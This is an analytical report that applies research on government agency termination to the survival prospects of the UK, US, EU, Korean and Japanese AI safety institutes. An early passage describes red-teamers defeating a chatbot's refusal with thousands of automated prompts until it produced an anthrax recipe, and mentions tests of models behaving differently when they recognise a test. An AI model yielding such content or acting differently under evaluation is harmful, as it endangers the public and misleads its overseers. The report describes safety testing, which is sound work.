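# The survival prospects of five government AI safety institutes, judged by research on agency termination

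## The five institutes and what counts as the end of an agency

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and studies ways to reduce the risks. The United Kingdom opened the first one in November 2023. Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). All of them are too new for anyone to observe how long they tend to last, but political scientists have studied how long other government agencies last, and what closes them, for about half a century.

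For a long time, the usual view was that a government agency, once created, lasts more or less forever. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, tested this view on 426 US federal agencies created after 1945 and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. That number depends heavily on what counts as an end, which is hard to decide for the AI institutes. The British and American institutes have both changed their names, and the British one has also changed departments.

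### The five bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute spends much of its time attacking AI models to learn what a malicious user could get out of them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts asking a chatbot for help making anthrax. When it refused, they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a step-by-step recipe. The staff share such findings with the developer, who tries to fix the weakness. Other teams measure how much of a cyberattack a model can carry out alone, or whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023, and in its founding paper the UK government described it as the next step after the Frontier AI Taskforce, an earlier state body for the same subject. It was first housed in the Department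 for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and is now in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026, which is probably low, since the institute itself counts more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards body of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It has been renamed twice since, so this report uses "the US center" for all three names. Its staff work on AI standards and also evaluate models, including foreign ones. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, mentions a report comparing the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. In July 2026 the center and the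 British institute jointly assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyberattack ability. Garance Burke of the Associated Press calls the center "tiny" in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The EU AI Office is the only regulator among the five institutes. Its staff oversee companies that supply general-purpose AI models (the kind behind chatbots) and check that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. They spend much of their time reading technical documentation, asking developers for more of it, and drafting the guidelines that companies work from. The European Commission created the office in early 2024 inside DG CONNECT, its directorate-general for digital policy. The structure it set out that May planned for about 140 staff in five units, only one of which was devoted to AI safety. The London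 institute resembles that unit fairly closely but the office as a whole only loosely.

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory, hosts it. At the launch, the government planned for a staff of about 30. The safety institute's researchers build tests and data sets to measure the risks of AI models, work on safety policy, and work with their counterparts abroad. The international network of AI safety institutes met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute.

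Japan's AI Safety Institute was founded in February 2024. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the economy ministry, and around a dozen ministries and agencies help set its direction. Much of its output is guidance, including manuals on how to evaluate an AI system and how to run a red-team exercise, which is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave. It began with two or three dozen people, many on loan from other employers.

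The table lists the institutes' names and hosts up to December 2026. For the EU, Korea and Japan, it gives the name and host at founding.

| Body | From | Name | Host body |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce (forerunner) | DSIT |
| UK | November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | DSIT |
| UK | February 2025 | AI Security Institute | DSIT |
| UK | July 2026 | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office |
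| US | 2023 | US AI Safety Institute | NIST, Commerce Department |
| US | June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | NIST, Commerce Department |
| US | Autumn 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST, Commerce Department |
| EU | 2024 | European AI Office | European Commission, DG CONNECT |
| South Korea | November 2024 | AI Safety Institute | ETRI |
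| Japan | February 2024 | AI Safety Institute | IPA |

### When an agency has ended

Lewis worked from the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of federal agencies, which has an appendix of all those terminated since 1933. He excluded agencies that had only changed their names or had moved whole into a larger organisation. In the remaining cases, either the government eliminated the agency and all its functions, or the agency's name, location and function all changed, so that its people and some of its tasks carried on but the organisation did not.

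Two cases from 1995 show the difference. After winning control of Congress, Republicans abolished the Bureau of Mines, along with its staff and most of its work. They also ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency, but most of its people and functions went to the US Geological Survey. Lewis considers the second case more debatable as a termination.

Termination means outright abolition or a change of name, place and function together. A transfer, the move of a whole unit from one host to another, counts as survival, and so does a change of name alone. This strict test gives a low count of terminations. Lewis notes that the share of terminated agencies would be higher if he included those whose missions had changed so much that they had become fundamentally different bodies.

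Lewis's test for a new agency is looser than his test for termination. It requires a new name and different functions, but no change of place. He did not count the Social Security Administration as new when it left its parent department and became independent in 1994, because it kept its name, though it took on some new responsibilities. Taken literally, the two tests are inconsistent, since an agency that gets a new name and new functions but stays where it is could be recorded as new while the old agency is never recorded as terminated.

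Lewis also excluded research bodies, such as the National Institute of Mental Health, and any office too small to be listed in the *Manual*. The British institute calls itself a research organisation, the Korean one is housed in a laboratory, and the US center is a small unit within a bureau within a department. Probably none of the five would have qualified, even if all had been American. A coder can still apply his definition of an ending to an organisation of any size or country, but his closure rates need more care because they describe larger and mostly more ordinary agencies.

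### Two hard cases

On paper the UK institute comes close to meeting the test for termination, because its name, remit and place in government have all changed within three years. In February 2025 the minister in charge, Peter Kyle (2025), announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He told the chair of a parliamentary committee that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and that he had given it a new team on criminal misuse. By the end of that year its director described "a clearer, more focused remit" in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT, and the UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists the institute among the parts that would move to the Cabinet Office.

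The institute still counts as a survivor because the changes did not all happen in the same year. Lewis recorded each agency once per calendar year, and neither 2025 nor 2026 contains all three changes. In 2025 the institute got a new name and a narrower focus but stayed in the same department. In 2026 it was only transferred, much like the Social Security Administration. Someone who compared only November 2023 with December 2026 could argue that it had ended, and Lewis does not say how close together the three changes must fall. But his underlying idea is the loss of organisational identity, and there is little sign of that here. The institute published research on 21 and 23 July 2026, the days before and after the government announced the move. At the end of November its web page footers still named the old department.

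The institute outlived DSIT, which was terminated by any definition. The government split DSIT's functions among several departments, and the DSIT name disappeared.

The US center is easier to classify under the rule, though its case is more troubling. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and dropped the word "safety", which officials explained as a shift towards innovation and standards. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, nevertheless told a House hearing that the old and new versions had "many of the same functions". The second renaming, in autumn 2026, mostly rearranged the words of the first and replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. NIST's general page on artificial intelligence, *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, uses the same term, so this looks like a change of vocabulary across NIST.

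The center has stayed inside NIST through both renamings. Under Lewis's rule, an agency that has not changed place is terminated only if it is abolished, so the center counts as a survivor whether or not its functions have changed. It is a clearer case of survival than the British institute, which has moved.

This is hard to reconcile with what happened at the center during 2026. In April it hired a director, whom the government fired within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Other people have left too, though Burke gives no number. The center stopped publishing its evaluations, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two anonymous former officials also told Burke that the center's staff had been asked to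 report informally to a White House office. Some observers would welcome this arrangement because they think closeness to the president brings prominence and perhaps money.

A count of terminations would miss all of this, but Lewis's argument for why terminations matter still applies. He argues that even if an agency's work usually carries on elsewhere, its location, the depth of political appointments in it and its nearness to the White House all shape the policies it carries out. By that reasoning, an informal line to the White House may matter more than either change of name, though no organisation chart would show it.

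### Hollowing out

A second outcome, hollowing out, covers such cases. An agency is hollowed out when it keeps its name but loses the staff, money, leadership or freedom to do its work. Outsiders can see some of these losses, such as when a directorship stays vacant, specialists leave and are not replaced, or publications stop. They can also track funding where a government publishes its budgets.

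One such sign proves little, as the UK institute illustrates. It had three heads between the second half of 2025 and August 2026. Oliver Ilott was followed by an interim director, Adam Beaumont from the intelligence agency GCHQ (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Beaumont then returned to GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete, a government adviser on AI who had helped to set up the institute, took over (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). A month later, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that the chief technology officer was stepping back from her full-time post. But the director's post did not stay vacant, and the technical staff had grown from just over 30 in May 2024 to more than 100 two years later. The institute was still publishing research in late October 2026.

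The UK institute faced a more serious threat in September, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. If it had not, the institute could have kept every employee and still lost a large part of its purpose, so access to models is one of the things to watch.

The US center has shown several signs at once for months, and it is the only one of the five that can plausibly be called partly hollowed out already, though it still has a budget and staff. Its halt in publishing is weaker evidence than its missing director and departing staff. The British institute also keeps much of its research private, and evaluators who share their results only inside government may still be busy.

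Hollowing out can also be undone. A new director and a larger budget could revive the US center within a year or so, whereas a government that has abolished an agency has to build the next one from nothing. Some hollowed-out agencies will recover and others will drift until they are closed, but how often each happens is unknown. Lewis recorded terminations but did not count agencies that were hollowed out and kept open. His figures can therefore help estimate an institute's chance of being closed, but estimates of its chance of being hollowed out rest on a few cases and a good deal of judgement. The two chances can move in opposite directions, so each predictor of survival has to be weighed against both.

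## How researchers measure an agency's risk of being closed

The simplest way to find out how long agencies last is to list them at one date and check how many still exist later. Herbert Kaufman did this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the book that started the debate. He compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 and 1973. Of those that existed in 1923, 27 had ended by 1973, or about 15%, and he concluded that agencies were generally durable.

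Kaufman's method made a low count of closures almost certain. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 appears on neither of his lists, so he could not count it. Lewis pointed this out and added that Kaufman looked only at agencies in cabinet departments, which may be less likely to be closed than independent ones.

Lewis closed the gap by including agencies no matter how briefly they lasted. He counted 251 endings among 426 agencies, which is 59%, though his article gives 62%. Even a correct percentage is hard to use, because it counts all surviving agencies equally, however long they have existed. His data stop at the end of 1997, so an agency created in 1946 had half a century in which to close, while one created in 1996 had less than two years.

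### Agency-years and the hazard rate

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can track how long each agency was observed as well as whether it closed. The basic unit is the agency-year, or one agency observed for one calendar year. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, its in-house adviser on science, in 1972 and closed it in 1995, so it accounts for 23 agency-years. Lewis's 426 agencies account for 6,550 in total.

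Suppose a study follows five agencies for ten years:

| Agency | Opens | Outcome | Agency-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Year 1 | Closes in year 3 | 3 |
| B | Year 1 | Still open at the end | 10 |
| C | Year 3 | Closes in year 7 | 5 |
| D | Year 6 | Still open at the end | 5 |
| E | Year 9 | Still open at the end | 2 |

Two agencies closed in 25 agency-years, so the average hazard rate is 2 divided by 25, or 8% a year. Agencies B, D and E were still open when the data ended, so nobody knows when they will close. Statisticians call such cases right-censored. The 25 agency-years include the years these three are known to have survived. The estimated risk would be far too high if it left them out and too low if it treated them as permanent.

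Lewis's data include 251 closures in 6,550 agency-years, so the same division gives an average closure rate of about 3.8% a year across all ages and circumstances. The hazard rate, by contrast, is the chance of closure at a particular age for an agency that has survived to that age.

Some published yearly rates are lower because they are calculated differently. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviews twelve survival studies and gives a yearly rate of 1.2% for Lewis's study, calculated by dividing the share of agencies that closed (62%) by the length of the study (52 years). This method understates the rate because most agencies were not open for the whole period. In the example above, it gives 4% a year (40% divided by ten years), which is half the true rate.

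Lewis's models assume that every surviving agency will eventually close, but some may never do so. When he reran the models, assigning the survivors another 10, 30, 50 or 100 years of life, the estimated effects of an agency's fixed features shrank but stayed statistically significant. His main figures may be somewhat too large if the survivors do close one day, and too small if they never do.

### Hazard ratios

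To find out which features protect an agency, Lewis used a Cox model, the most common tool in survival analysis. It has this form:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is an agency's hazard rate at age t, and h₀(t) is the rate for an agency with every x at zero. Each x is a feature of the agency or its circumstances, often coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each b is a coefficient the researcher estimates from the data. If one agency's x₁ is one higher than another's and their other features are the same, dividing the first agency's rate by the second's leaves exp(b₁), which is the hazard ratio.

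Lewis's coefficient for agencies that were meant from the start to be temporary is 1.30, so their risk of closing is exp(1.30), or about 3.7, times that of similar permanent agencies. If a permanent agency had a 4% chance of closing in some year, a similar temporary one would have about a 15% chance. Negative coefficients give ratios below 1, so his coefficient of −0.73 for agencies with a founding statute becomes a ratio of 0.48. The ratios multiply because the coefficients add. A temporary agency with a founding statute therefore has 3.7 × 0.48, or about 1.8, times the risk of a permanent agency without one.

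The standard error on the coefficient for temporary agencies is 0.33, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.65 to 1.95. Converted to hazard ratios, that range is 1.9 to 7.0, so temporary agencies are clearly at more risk, but the estimate of 3.7 is imprecise.

*Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014), the main British study, miscalculates every range it prints for a hazard ratio, although the ratios themselves are right. For regulators compared with bodies that represent interest groups, it gives a ratio of 0.50 with a range of 0.10 to 0.91. Greasley and Hanretty seem to have applied the margin around the coefficient directly to the ratio. Converting the two ends of the coefficient's range gives 0.34 to 0.75, which makes this finding firmer.

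A Cox model also assumes that a feature multiplies the risk by the same factor at every age. Lewis tested this assumption and found no reason to reject it. Greasley and Hanretty found that it failed for public corporations, which are state bodies funded mostly by fees. By their coefficients, a new public corporation has about 14 times the risk of a new advisory body, but the two risks are roughly equal by year five. Many of these corporations were companies on their way to privatisation, so they either ended quickly or lasted a long time. A feature that protects an institute in its third year may therefore protect it less in its tenth.

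Cox models also do not estimate the underlying rate, h₀(t). They give only hazard ratios, so a researcher who wants an actual probability has to take that rate from another source.

Greasley and Hanretty also report that, for two agencies picked at random, their model correctly predicts which will last longer about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A ranking of five institutes contains ten pairs, so even if the British findings carried over perfectly, about three pairs would probably be in the wrong order, and more if the institutes closely resemble one another.

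### Why the risk rises and then falls

Older writers expected agencies to be most at risk of closure when they are new. Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that an agency gains allies among the people it serves, so it becomes safer each year it survives. In theories of agency design, by contrast, an agency's founders protect it at first, and it becomes more likely to be closed as they lose power.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed a third pattern. They reasoned that a politician who creates an agency does not know whether it will bungle its work or do things the politician never wanted. Such events are rare, or at least politicians rarely hear of them, because newspapers seldom report on an agency that is doing its job. The politician knows how often an average agency causes trouble and has to learn from experience whether this one is worse.

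Closing an agency also takes money and political effort. The government has to pay off or relocate staff, win over the agency's supporters and usually move its programmes elsewhere. When Republicans wanted to abolish the Department of Energy, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress in 1996 that the overwhelming majority of its programmes would continue anyway. Rebuilding the same agency afterwards is close to impossible.

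Carpenter and Lewis turn this into a rule. Let Z(t) be the losses an agency has caused by age t, and let λ be the losses an average agency causes each year. The agency's excess is then

S(t) = Z(t) − λt

with a starting value that can be set to zero. The politician should close the agency the first time S(t) passes C + V, where C is the cost of closing it and V is the value of waiting to learn more. V is always positive. A politician who follows the rule therefore keeps an agency open for some time after its excess losses have passed the cost of closure, because the recent trouble might have been bad luck.

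Suppose an average agency causes half a unit of loss a year and the limit, C + V, is 3 units. An agency that causes two units a year builds up an excess of 1.5 units a year and reaches the limit in year two. One that causes one unit a year reaches it in year six. One that causes 0.4 units a year moves further from the limit and will probably never close. Actual losses occur at random, so closing dates would vary around these. Nearly every agency is safe in its first months, because even a bad one's losses take time to add up. The risk of closure rises as politicians identify the bad agencies and falls once most of those have closed.

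To measure how an agency's risk of being closed changes with age, Carpenter and Lewis took Lewis's data and removed the temporary agencies, two courts and a few entries that did not belong. That left 398 agencies, of which 227 (57%) had ended. They found that the risk rises and then falls. In one of their models, a shape parameter below 1 means that the risk rises before it falls, and one above 1 means that it falls from the start. They estimated 0.74, with a standard error of 0.05. But the model allows only those two shapes, so it could not have shown a risk that keeps rising.

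The timing of the peak is much less clear. Their abstract puts it at five years, but their fitted curves peak somewhere between year five and year twelve, and their conclusion calls twelve the best estimate. A looser model, which estimates each of the first twenty years separately, has its early peak in either year two or year five. They also use that model to compare year five with year one, the most direct test against Downs, and the difference is significant only at the 10% level. The estimated risk in year nineteen is as high as in year two, though few agencies were left by then. The risk is probably low in the first year and raised for much of the next decade, but these results don't date the peak precisely to year five.

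A second American dataset gives some support. *Explaining the survival of public organizations* (van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018) followed 142 independent federal agencies, those outside the cabinet departments, up to 2011. The yearly risk of closure for agencies aged three to nine was a bit more than three times the risk for younger agencies, and about as many times the risk for those aged nine to eighteen. The researchers chose these age bands because they fitted the data best, which makes the result look a little stronger than it is, and some of the agencies are also in Lewis's data. Findings in the wider literature conflict. In the review by Kuipers and colleagues, four studies found that being new endangers an agency, two found that it protects the agency, and one found no effect. There is more agreement that old agencies are safer.

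Even if the curve is real, learning may not cause it. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that the same shape could appear if an agency's founders protect it at first, then lose power, and the agency later finds new allies. The curve remained when they controlled for changes of party in the White House and Congress, which counts in favour of learning. But they did not test their model's most telling prediction, that closures come soon after visible failures.

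*The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) studied British executive agencies, which carry out government services under published targets, from 1989 to 2012. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them. If ministers learned about agencies in the way the model describes, missing targets should have made closure more likely. Ministers may learn from scandals and ignore target reports, but the simpler reading is that performance had little to do with closure.

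All five AI institutes are two or three years old, so they are past the low-risk first year and entering the period of higher risk. Their age raises the risk by about the same amount for all of them, so it does little to rank them. Carpenter and Lewis suggest that risk peaks later for agencies whose work is hard to observe. That might apply to the UK institute and the US center, which keep much of their testing private, but nobody has measured how much later the peak comes.

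### Different datasets count different endings

Britain has no official list of closed agencies like the one in the *United States Government Manual*, so Greasley and Hanretty worked out the closures themselves. They went through the yearly editions of two government directories and treated a body as closed if it was missing from two editions in a row. If it was missing from one and then returned, they assumed a clerical error. They then checked each possible closure against parliamentary records and newspapers, and relied on the directory where they found nothing else. The resulting data cover 723 bodies and 420 closures between 1985 and 2008, with a median age at closure of ten years.

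The bodies all worked at arm's length from ministers and included both large regulators and small committees of outside experts. The two researchers also sorted them by purpose, such as regulation or expert advice. Working separately, they agreed on 76% of the cases, and they settled the rest by discussion. That agreement is only moderate, so any finding about an agency's purpose is less certain than its margin of error suggests.

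Their definition of an ending is much broader than Lewis's. It includes mergers, splits and replacements, because they wanted to know when outsiders would have to revise their beliefs about a body. When the government dissolved the Apple and Pear Research Council in 2003 and gave its work to the Horticultural Development Council, they recorded the first as ended and the second as surviving. They also count a new name as an ending if it signals a discontinuity. By that standard, the UK institute would probably count as having ended in February 2025 and the US center in June 2025.

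Even researchers who study the same country disagree about whether a reorganized agency counts as a new one. In 1949 the US government moved the National Archives into another agency and renamed it. Lewis treats the result as a new agency, while van Witteloostuijn and colleagues treat it as the old one because it kept the same head, staff and building.

Dividing endings by agency-years shows how far apart the datasets are:

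| Study | Bodies | Years covered | Endings | Agency-years | Endings per 100 agency-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 426 US agencies | 1946–1997 | 251 | 6,550 | 3.8 |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 of the same agencies | 1946–1997 | 227 | 6,299 | 3.6 |
| van Witteloostuijn and colleagues | 142 independent US agencies | 1933–2011 | 74 | 5,091 | 1.5 |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 UK arm's-length bodies | 1985–2008 | 420 | 5,713 | 7.4 |

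The highest rate is about five times the lowest. Some of the gap comes from the definitions and some from the kinds of body counted, since nearly half of the British agency-years belong to advisory bodies, which often have few staff and no budget of their own. National politics may also contribute, but the figures alone are not enough to separate these causes. The count is also high in the other British dataset, on executive agencies, where 109 of 153 ended within 23 years, according to Kuipers and colleagues, who suspect that its definition is biased towards finding endings.

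Researchers can avoid choosing one definition by recording each kind of ending separately. Yesilkagit (2021), in *Termination, aggregation, or replacement?*, did this for 483 Dutch agencies set up between 1945 and 2012. He used a competing-risks model, which gives each kind of ending its own hazard rate and accounts for the fact that an agency that has ended in one way can no longer end in another. He found that outright closure, merger into a larger body and replacement by a successor have different causes.

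Some studies pool mergers and closures, which can hide the effect of a feature that makes mergers more likely and closures less likely. The pooled hazard ratio could come out near 1, as if the feature didn't matter. For a small AI institute inside a large host, merger seems at least as plausible as closure, so a pooled ratio may be a poor guide to the risk of either.

### The agencies missing from the data

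Besides research bodies and very small offices, Lewis left out bodies that only give advice, organisations shared with other countries, and support offices that every department has. Greasley and Hanretty left out executive agencies, National Health Service bodies and everything under the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments. They studied arm's-length bodies, so their data did not include divisions inside ministries.

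Most of the AI institutes fall into these gaps because they are small units inside larger hosts. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues excluded the component parts of agencies because these units "perish much more easily and frequently" than the agencies that contain them. They also excluded bureaus in cabinet departments, which they said depend on the whims of executives. If they are right, Lewis's figure of 3.8% a year is more likely to be too low for the AI institutes than too high. Research bodies may do better than other small units, since scientists outside government might defend them, but these datasets can't show whether they do.

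The closest match to the institutes is in Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll's *Ministerial influence on the machinery of government* (2020), which tracked 2,682 divisions and subdivisions of Dutch ministries between 1980 and 2014. A Dutch minister can reorganise units at this level without asking parliament, which is one reason to expect them to change often. Because the study examined how politics reshapes ministries, it counted every kind of change, from a new name to abolition. Its results are therefore a better guide to how often an institute will be reorganised than to how often one will disappear.

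Carpenter and Lewis also did not count hollowed-out agencies as closed. They thought that agencies rarely survive in name only, though they give no figures to support this, and that deep budget cuts often come before a formal closure anyway. If they are right about budget cuts, a hollowed-out agency is more likely to be formally closed than other agencies of the same age and legal form. The empty director's post and the departures at the US center would then be signs that it may be closed, as well as losses in themselves.

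## What happens when the government changes

When a government creates an agency, some politicians usually oppose it, and they can try to abolish it if they later win power. Lewis treats this as one of the main dangers to an agency and gives the end of the Bureau of Agricultural Economics as an example. The bureau had annoyed members of Congress with its forecasts of cotton prices, and southern conservatives with a survey of a Mississippi community that touched on race. The Farm Bureau Federation, a conservative farmers' lobby, had opposed it all along. These opponents succeeded only after Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953. His agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, abolished the bureau and gave its work to two other services.

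Party also affects how politicians respond to an agency's failures. In 1950 and 1951 Congress investigated the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, and both parties concluded that outsiders had influenced its loans. Democrats wanted to keep the corporation and put a single administrator in charge, while Republicans wanted to abolish it.

### The American estimates

Lewis assumed that each party is more likely to close agencies that the other one created. For each year of an agency's existence, he recorded whether the president belonged to a different party than the president at its founding, which was true of about 46% of agency-years. He did the same for the House majority (23%) and noted whether one party controlled both Congress and the White House.

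A president of the other party raises an agency's hazard rate by about 67%. The 95% range, based on the standard error, is roughly 20% to 130%, so the risk clearly rises but by an uncertain amount. The extra risk lasts throughout that presidency, while Lewis's evidence for a further increase early in a new administration is weaker. One-party control of Congress and the White House roughly doubles the hazard rate, even if that party founded the agency. Lewis attributes this to an agency's defenders being more likely to hold at least one branch under divided government. A new majority in the House makes little difference by itself.

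An agency is most at risk of termination when one party founded it under unified control and the other party later gains unified control. Lewis puts the combined increase in risk at 236%, but he seems to have added the separate percentages. The ratios should be multiplied, and his coefficients then give a risk about 4.9 times that of an agency still under the divided government that created it. The risk is about 2.8 times that of an agency whose founders have kept unified control, which is a fairer comparison.

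Party labels are a crude measure, so Lewis also used scores that place presidents and members of Congress on one ideological scale. The hazard rate was 46% higher when the ideological gap between the founding president and the current one was large than when it was small. This is similar to the result with party labels, so the finding is less likely to depend on how he coded party.

Lewis's formula can be applied to the US center. The Biden administration created the center in 2023, when Republicans held the House. Since January 2025 Republicans have held the presidency and both chambers. The center therefore has an unfriendly president and a unified government, but not a new House majority. Multiplying the ratios for the first two conditions gives 3.3. Including Lewis's finding that agencies close more often under Republican presidents in general raises the figure to 4.8.

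Even with these ratios, survival is the most likely outcome. If the center's chance of closure had been 3% in Biden's last year, a ratio of 3.3 would raise it to about 10% a year under Trump, or roughly one in five over 2025 and 2026 together. The center's survival so far is therefore weak evidence against Lewis's findings.

By the same arithmetic, a Democratic majority in either chamber would cut the center's risk by about half, because it would end unified government. His coding would also misclassify a Democratic House as an unfriendly majority, because Republicans held the House when a Democratic administration set up the center. His estimate for that variable is small, so the mistake would change the result little here, but it shows that party labels are only a loose guide to who wants an agency closed.

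### Why the British studies disagree

Greasley and Hanretty estimated that ideological distance from the founding government had almost no effect on the closure of British agencies, with a hazard ratio of 1.001. The range, once converted correctly, runs from 0.89 to 1.12, so if distance matters at all for these bodies, it doesn't matter much. They had expected turnover to matter even more in Britain, because a government with a Commons majority has no separately elected president to block it from closing its opponents' agencies.

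They offer three possible reasons. British governments may not design agencies to favour their own side. The parties may avoid closing agencies because they expect revenge when they next lose power. Or agencies may follow a new government's wishes closely enough that ministers have no need to close them. The last reason fits the AI institutes best, since ministers or officials can redirect a small unit without abolishing it.

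Individual cases can still look like the American pattern. A Conservative government set up the Office of the National Lottery (OFLOT) in the early 1990s. Its head resigned in early 1998 after a libel case involving two of the original bidders for the lottery licence, and in April the new Labour government announced that a commission would replace the office. The office had faced both a scandal and a change of governing party, and Labour favoured a non-profit operator at the time. Labour had set up the Food Standards Agency, and after the party lost power in 2010, the press reported that the new government might abolish the agency. It survived but lost its responsibility for food labelling and authenticity to government departments, a change that a count of closures would miss.

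James and colleagues did find a political effect in Britain. Ministers closed executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, apparently to make their own mark, and heavy media attention to an agency strengthened the effect. Missed targets had no visible effect on closures, and the replacement agencies performed no better than the old ones, so it is hard to defend these closures as a way of removing poor performers.

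The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different kinds of turnover. Greasley and Hanretty placed each government on a left-right scale by analysing the text of its budget speeches, then measured how far the current government stood from the one that created the agency. A new minister from the same party would hardly change that distance. Their data also contain only one transfer of power between parties, in 1997, so they offer little evidence of what a new party does. James and colleagues looked at changes of departmental minister as well as of prime minister and government, and ministers change far more often.

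Governments often create arm's-length bodies to reassure outsiders, such as investors, that ministers will not interfere, and closing one damages that assurance. Fewer outsiders treat an executive agency as a promise of this kind, so a minister who wants to look busy can reorganise one with less loss of trust.

A third study, *Agency termination in the UK*, fills part of the gap in the data after 2008. It examined the coalition government's review of October 2010, which the press called the "bonfire of the quangos". Labour had been in office for 13 years, so the new government could have targeted many bodies its opponents had created. Political turnover did not significantly predict which bodies were marked for abolition or merger, but advisory bodies were five times more likely than others to be marked. This is only one review, but it supports Greasley and Hanretty's finding with a change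 of governing party that their data did not cover.

The evidence on publicity is less settled. *Mass Administrative Reorganization, Media Attention, and the Paradox of Information* (2015) studied the same coalition reorganisation and argues that an agency's prominence among a party's supporters affects its fate directly, while a high media profile can disrupt the government's ordinary monitoring of the agency and make decisions about it less clear. The AI institutes have had far more press coverage than their size would suggest, so the finding by James and colleagues is a reason for concern, though it may not hold in every case.

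The British AI institute resembles the executive agencies more than the arm's-length bodies, because it is part of a department and works for ministers. So a new minister or prime minister is probably a bigger threat to it than a new governing party.

### Units inside ministries

Kuipers and colleagues found that party turnover had no consistent effect on units within the Dutch ministries they studied. According to the coefficients in their main table, the arrival of a minister from a different party significantly raised the chance of reorganisation in three of the 12 ministries (Foreign Affairs, Social Affairs and Defence), lowered it in four, and had an unclear effect in the other five. In their text, they count the ministries slightly differently but also describe mixed effects. They had expected turnover to increase reorganisation in every ministry and found the opposite results puzzling.

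They also cite research on nine western European countries, which found that ministries were most likely to be redesigned within a year of a new prime minister or a change in the parties in cabinet. Ideological change had only a very weak effect. Together with the British studies, this suggests that reorganisation in parliamentary systems depends more on new people arriving than on how much their politics differ from their predecessors'.

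Whether a government is left-wing or right-wing has a modest effect on agencies, but one that is more consistent across countries than the effect of party turnover. More right-wing governments reorganised more in eight of the 12 Dutch ministries, and less only in Education and Culture. In Britain, right-wing governments closed more agencies when public debt was at ordinary levels. Lewis's result for Republican presidents in the United States is similar. Right-wing parties often promise a smaller state, and closing agencies is a visible way to keep that promise. The effect may be weaker for a body that works on security.

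### The US center since January 2025

Donald Trump campaigned on repealing Biden's executive order on AI and revoked it on his first day back in office, so the center had opponents from the start. The new administration renamed the center and changed its emphasis but did not close it. Stanciuc describes the renaming as part of a wider loosening of federal oversight, under which developers submit new models for review voluntarily.

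The more serious disruption came in the administration's second year. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as the center's director. Accounts of what followed differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing his entry formalities. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. The Post's anonymous sources said officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration for months.

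The second account is probably closer to the truth. It matches ABC News's reporting, and the department's version does not explain why the department changed its mind so late. Either way, the episode only partly fits Lewis's mechanism. Trump's own officials selected Burns, and the objection was about his former employer, not an old argument over whether the center should exist.

His replacement, Chris Fall, was a more conventional choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had been advising the deputy commerce secretary. When he resigned in July, a department official said that everyone had understood from the beginning that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Even if that is true, the center looks no more stable, because the department had replaced a director who lasted days with one it intended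 to be temporary.

Arvind Raman, the acting director since Fall left, had been sworn in as head of NIST only three weeks earlier, on 30 June. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the department expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. By 8 November, 16 weeks later, it had not done so.

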